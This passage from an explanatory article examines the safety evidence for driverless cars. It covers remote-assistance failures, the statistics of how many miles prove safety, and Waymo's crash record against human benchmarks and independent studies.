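- the agent has to understand the scene, including what happened before the request;
- the agent needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem;
- the company has to keep the agents' own mistakes rare, because the car often cannot detect them.

On 12 January the car in Austin requested help at the right moment and had time to wait for it, but the person who responded gave the wrong answer. Such errors matter more as a fleet grows. Suppose a fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week, its cars request help with roughly one in ten, and one answer in 500 wrongly tells a car to go. On average, one car a week would then pass a stopped bus on a person's instructions, even though one error in 500 would be a respectable rate for someone who glances at video from unfamiliar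 streets all day.

A second agent could check every answer that sends a car past a possible school bus. If the two agents made mistakes independently, both would be wrong once in 250,000 questions. But they would be watching the same video, and a view that misled one would often mislead the other, just as a shared cause can disable two sensor channels. The car could also wait whenever its software still estimates a fair chance that the stop arm is out, whatever the agent says, because a needless wait usually delays the car by a minute, while wrongly passing the bus could kill a child.

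In an information request, NHTSA asked Waymo what part remote assistance played in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped bus, and asked for video of every exchange between a car and remote assistance about such a decision. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use remote operators.

Remote operators who steer a car can cause crashes more directly. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, writes that one of four crashes Tesla had newly reported to NHTSA was officially classed as a collision involving a remote operator. Such a crash provides little evidence about the driving network, but it belongs in the service's safety record.

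Remote assistance can also fail when too many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked junctions until the company suspended its service. Waymo says its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent, and so many did so at once that the replies were delayed. Whether the driving network had been trained end-to-end made no evident difference to this failure.

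The number of agents at work at any moment follows from a simple product:

agents busy = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

If 800 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes one minute, about 13 agents are busy at a time. If a power cut makes every car ask once every four minutes, the company needs 200. A company that employs 30 would look well staffed on a normal day. Once requests arrive faster than people can answer them, the queue keeps growing, and cars stopped to wait hold up others, which may then ask for help too. Koopman wants companies to plan for such surges, including those that a hurricane or an earthquake would cause.

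Waymo responded by sending its cars information about local power cuts so that they could make fewer requests to its agents when crossing junctions where the traffic lights were out. This reduces the agents' workload by returning more decisions to the software. It is safe only if the cars still send a request when a junction is dangerous for another reason, such as a police officer directing traffic.

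## How many miles are enough, and what the crash record shows

A single failure can show how a system goes wrong, but estimating how often it fails requires counting both crashes and miles driven. Rarer harms take more miles to measure. The largest driverless fleet in the United States has only now driven about as many miles as the simplest calculation requires for deaths.

### The rule of three

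Suppose that harmful events happen independently of one another at a steady rate of λ per mile. The number of events in n miles then follows the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k events is:

P(k) = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) ÷ k!

For k = 0 this is simply e^(−λn). If a fleet has driven n miles without an event, an assessor can rule out any rate that would have made such a clean record unlikely. Setting the limit at 5% gives:

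e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3

If a system completes n trials without a crash, its true crash rate is below 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 simulated drives without a crash, for example, the true crash rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* reports that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million vehicle miles. A fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. With one death it would need about 430 million miles, and with two about 570 million. The required distance grows as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which raises the distance a fleet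 must drive without a death to about 300 million miles.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, did this calculation with the rate for 2013 and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that. The two researchers then asked how far a fleet that does have crashes must drive to show that it is better than human drivers:

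n = λ₁ × [ (1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁) ]²

Here λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the fleet's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
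| The fleet's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Detecting the improvement in the death rate takes 11 billion miles, or 5 billion if an even chance of detecting it is good enough. Detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, with the same chance of detection as in the 11 billion figure.

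A large improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, it gives 177 million miles. That is too low, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. The formula replaces the Poisson distribution with a normal curve, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) describes as inaccurate when crashes are few. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 580 million miles, still far below 11 billion.

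Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. That conclusion has held up, as the evidence on driverless cars' safety now comes largely from trips with public passengers.

### A billion hours, and what an update does to the count

Showing that a system meets the target of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not show this. Their example from NASA is stricter, allowing one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, one copy of such a system would run for 1.1 million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure.

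They assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Carmakers can run far more, so a million cars that each drive an hour a day would log three billion hours in about eight years, but the software would have to stay the same throughout.

When a developer corrects a program, the hours run on the old version no longer directly measure the new version's failure rate. The developer has to estimate that rate from the trend in earlier versions. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and at ten inputs a second the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

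The case for restarting the count of miles after a software change is stronger for a neural network than for ordinary code, because a programmer who changes one line can often tell which behaviour it affects, while retraining may change every weight. When Codevilla and colleagues retrained one network on the same data, its success rates differed by up to 42 percentage points.

Restarting the mile count with each software release discards a great deal of evidence. In its update at 170 million miles, Waymo said its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so a release in use for two months covers about 35 million. If nobody dies in those miles, the rule of three shows only that the death rate is below about 8.6 per 100 million miles, nearly eight times the national average. Serious injuries are common enough to be more informative. Human drivers on the same streets would be in about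 seven serious-injury crashes over 35 million miles, so a release with none would be demonstrably better than human drivers.

Most of the system usually carries over from one update to the next, so treating every update as a new driver is too strict. But pooling all releases, as Waymo does in its published figures, is too lenient for judging whether this month's software is safe, because a single release can introduce a serious fault, as the one behind the school-bus recall did. Waymo responds that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics, that recent miles dominate the total anyway, and that each release goes through its own safety review.

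### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver behind the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than its benchmark for human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The figures include crashes that someone else caused.

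Waymo reports 94.82% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55 crashes. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 expected crashes for human drivers, so Waymo had 3.

With only three events, chance can greatly affect the estimate. The usual 95% range for the long-run average is 0.6 to 8.8 events, because an average of 8.8 would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 0.6 would produce three or more equally rarely. Dividing these limits by 58 puts Waymo's rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%. The table applies the same method to other outcomes, treating the human figure as exact.

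| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Any injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Any injury, pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
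| Any injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo's rates imply one serious-injury crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere. In Atlanta, zero crashes counts as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes there. When about two are expected, none will occur by chance about one time in seven.

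Waymo (2026) reports 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in its 170-million-mile update, and 94% fewer by March 2026. All three percentages are consistent with a count that stayed at three while the miles grew. If so, Waymo's cars drove roughly 100 million miles without a new serious-injury crash, where human drivers would have had about 20. That would suggest the driver keeps improving, although slow police paperwork could account for part of the gap.

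The reduction in injury crashes has barely changed since the fleet was small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an early analysis of 7.1 million miles that had already found 80% fewer injury crashes.

Neither Waymo nor human drivers come close to aviation standards. At an average of 25 mph, the speed Kalra and Paddock assumed, Waymo's cars have driven for about 11 million hours, with one serious-injury crash every 3.6 million hours. Human drivers would have had one about every 190,000 hours. The aviation target of one failure in a billion hours is about 280 times stricter than Waymo's rate, but it counts only equipment failures, while Waymo's crashes include those that other drivers caused.

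### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo takes its benchmark from state records of crashes reported to the police and from official estimates of how far people drive. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Three further choices affect the result.

The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. The second rate is the right comparison because a driverless fleet's crash rate includes only the fleet's own vehicles. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a driverless fleet with the lower figure would make its crash rate look about 70% higher, relative to human drivers, than it is.

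Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the rate by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. Without this correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks have no such correction, so missing human reports would make Waymo's advantage on those outcomes look smaller than it is.

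The last adjustment is for location. Busy districts have more crashes per mile, and robotaxis spend much of their time in them:

benchmark = sum over districts of (share of Waymo's miles × human crash rate)

Suppose people drive the same number of miles in a quiet suburb, where they have one crash per million miles, and in a city centre, where they have five. Their average rate is three crashes per million miles. A fleet that does 80% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1, or 4.2.

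The overall result depends most on the benchmark for San Francisco. The adjusted injury rate there is 6.71 per million miles, against 1.95 in Phoenix, and the city accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected over Waymo's miles at the benchmark rates. If San Francisco's true rate were half as high, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 76%. Only a very large error in the benchmark would eliminate the reduction.

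The adjustment does not account for time of day or weather within a city. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison disadvantages a fleet that drives more at night than ordinary drivers do.

### Who did the counting

Much of the evidence comes from Waymo or from studies it took part in, an objection Quartz relays from the Los Angeles Times. Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report its crashes and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Others have now done their own work.

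The most useful comparison is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's researchers read the crash reports and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 such crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

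The two studies agree less closely on individual cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. It found 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The studies cover different years and different kinds of crash, so they can both be right, but the choice of method affects the San Francisco result most.

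IIHS still depends on companies for the crash reports and on Waymo for the mileage. Company narratives can bias an analysis. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify them. The recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of these that way from the companies' descriptions. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the main result. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking could lower this ratio by causing automated cars to be hit more often, but Jang found no sign of that in how the cars were moving at impact.

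The method compares types of crash and needs no mileage, so it covers every company that reports crashes. It cannot show whether any company's vehicles crash less often than human drivers do.

### Objections that reach further

Jang's most awkward finding for Waymo is that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless crashes and comparable human ones. About half of driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the car who could be hurt. Among the 167 driverless crashes in this part of the study, 28% caused an injury, compared with 44% of those in which the automated car had a passenger and 66% of comparable human crashes.

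Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, inside or outside its car, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat. The airbag figures support Waymo. Empty cars make its record look somewhat better, but they do not explain the gap with the benchmark. A rough test is to raise Waymo's 183 injury crashes by the ratio of 44 to 28, as if every car had carried a passenger. That gives about 285, still 72% below the benchmark.

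The count of three serious-injury crashes could also be too low. Waymo uses the police report to classify a crash as serious, and lists the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would double the count and reduce the advantage from 95% to 90%.

A harder comparison would be with sober, attentive people in modern cars, and insurance claims allow a partial one. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars. The study, a collaboration between Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, adjusts for the age of the car but not for whether the driver was drunk.

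Professional drivers are another possible standard. Andrew Miller, in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, quotes a report by Impact NYC that found a "significantly higher" rate of serious or fatal crashes for Waymo than for New York's for-hire cars. Miller says this is wrong, and it is hard to believe given Waymo's own figures of three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, or one every 90 million. To do better, New York's for-hire cars would have to drive further between serious-injury crashes than Americans on average drive between road deaths. Different definitions of a serious injury seem a more likely explanation for the finding.

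The record is also limited to surface streets in five mapped urban areas with little snow. Remote agents help the cars, so the record measures the whole service rather than the cars alone. Waymo cites an independent audit of its remote assistance, which can help show whether the arrangement is sound but can't show how much the agents and the software each contribute.

It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths, so even a record with none would only just pass the rule of three. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has too few miles for a significant result and doesn't report deaths separately. It cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the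 driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but a rare fault that kills without first causing many lesser injuries would not show up in these figures yet.

### Which system the record describes

Waymo's record is strong evidence that a system built around learned networks can drive more safely than people do in the places where it operates. It is also strong evidence against the sceptics' broadest claim, that such networks fail too often for anyone to build a safe car with them.

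The narrower dispute is about a single network with nothing to check it, which Waymo has not put on the road. Waymo's jointly trained network works with radar and laser sensors, a validation layer and remote agents. Crash counts don't show how often the validation layer overrules the network or how many of the rejected paths would have ended in a crash, and an assessor would need both numbers to divide the credit between the network and the rest of the system.

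A modular design alone does not produce such a record either. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source modular driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average person. How well a company builds and tests its system may matter more than which design it chooses.

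### Tesla, Wayve and Chinese robotaxis

Judging a crash rate fairly requires the number of driverless miles, a count of crashes above a common threshold, and a human benchmark from the same streets. In the United States, IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless mileage. IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all other companies, but could not calculate rates without knowing how many miles those companies' cars had driven.

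The same gap affects the crash reports from Tesla's driverless service, and a new service also has too few miles to judge its safety by serious crashes. On streets like those Waymo drives on, human drivers have about 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles. A million miles without one is almost no evidence that a company's cars are safe, because an average human driver would have about a four-in-five chance of doing the same.

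Tesla's much larger total comes from supervised driving. Leaving aside crashes that the person at the wheel causes, the rate is:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver fails to catch

If the software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver catches all but one in 1,000, the car crashes once in 10 million miles. Software that errs once in a million miles, with a driver who misses one error in ten, has the same crash rate. The second system's software makes dangerous errors a hundredth as often, but crash rates recorded under supervision don't show the difference. Drivers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, since IIHS warns that monotonous supervision tires people and that many trust the technology too much.

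Drivers also choose when to switch the software on. If they use it mostly on motorways and take over in difficult places, its crash rate will look low compared with the average for all roads.

Wayve's supervised miles have the same ambiguity. Chinese robotaxi fleets would need a benchmark from Chinese streets, since speeds, traffic and the threshold for calling the police all differ. A difference between rates in Wuhan and Phoenix would reflect the cities as much as the systems. Total distance driven and the number of takeovers can't substitute for a count of people hurt.

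### Robots in factories and homes

Tests of learned controllers on robot arms, such as the LIBERO benchmarks and the patch experiments, report the share of tasks completed. This measures usefulness but not safety, because dropping a cup and striking a person each count as one failure.

The rule of three shows how much testing a safety claim would need. Suppose a household robot completes 500 test tasks without hurting anyone. Its true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.6% per task, which at 20 tasks a day is about one injury every eight days. To support a claim of less than one injury in ten years of such use, the developer would need about 220,000 tasks without an injury, all with the same software and in homes like those of its customers.

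Factory robots have long records of use, but many work behind fences or stop when someone comes near. Their injury figures, like Waymo's, measure the safety of the controller and its safeguards together, so a good record behind a fence is little evidence of how safe the same robot arm would be in a kitchen.
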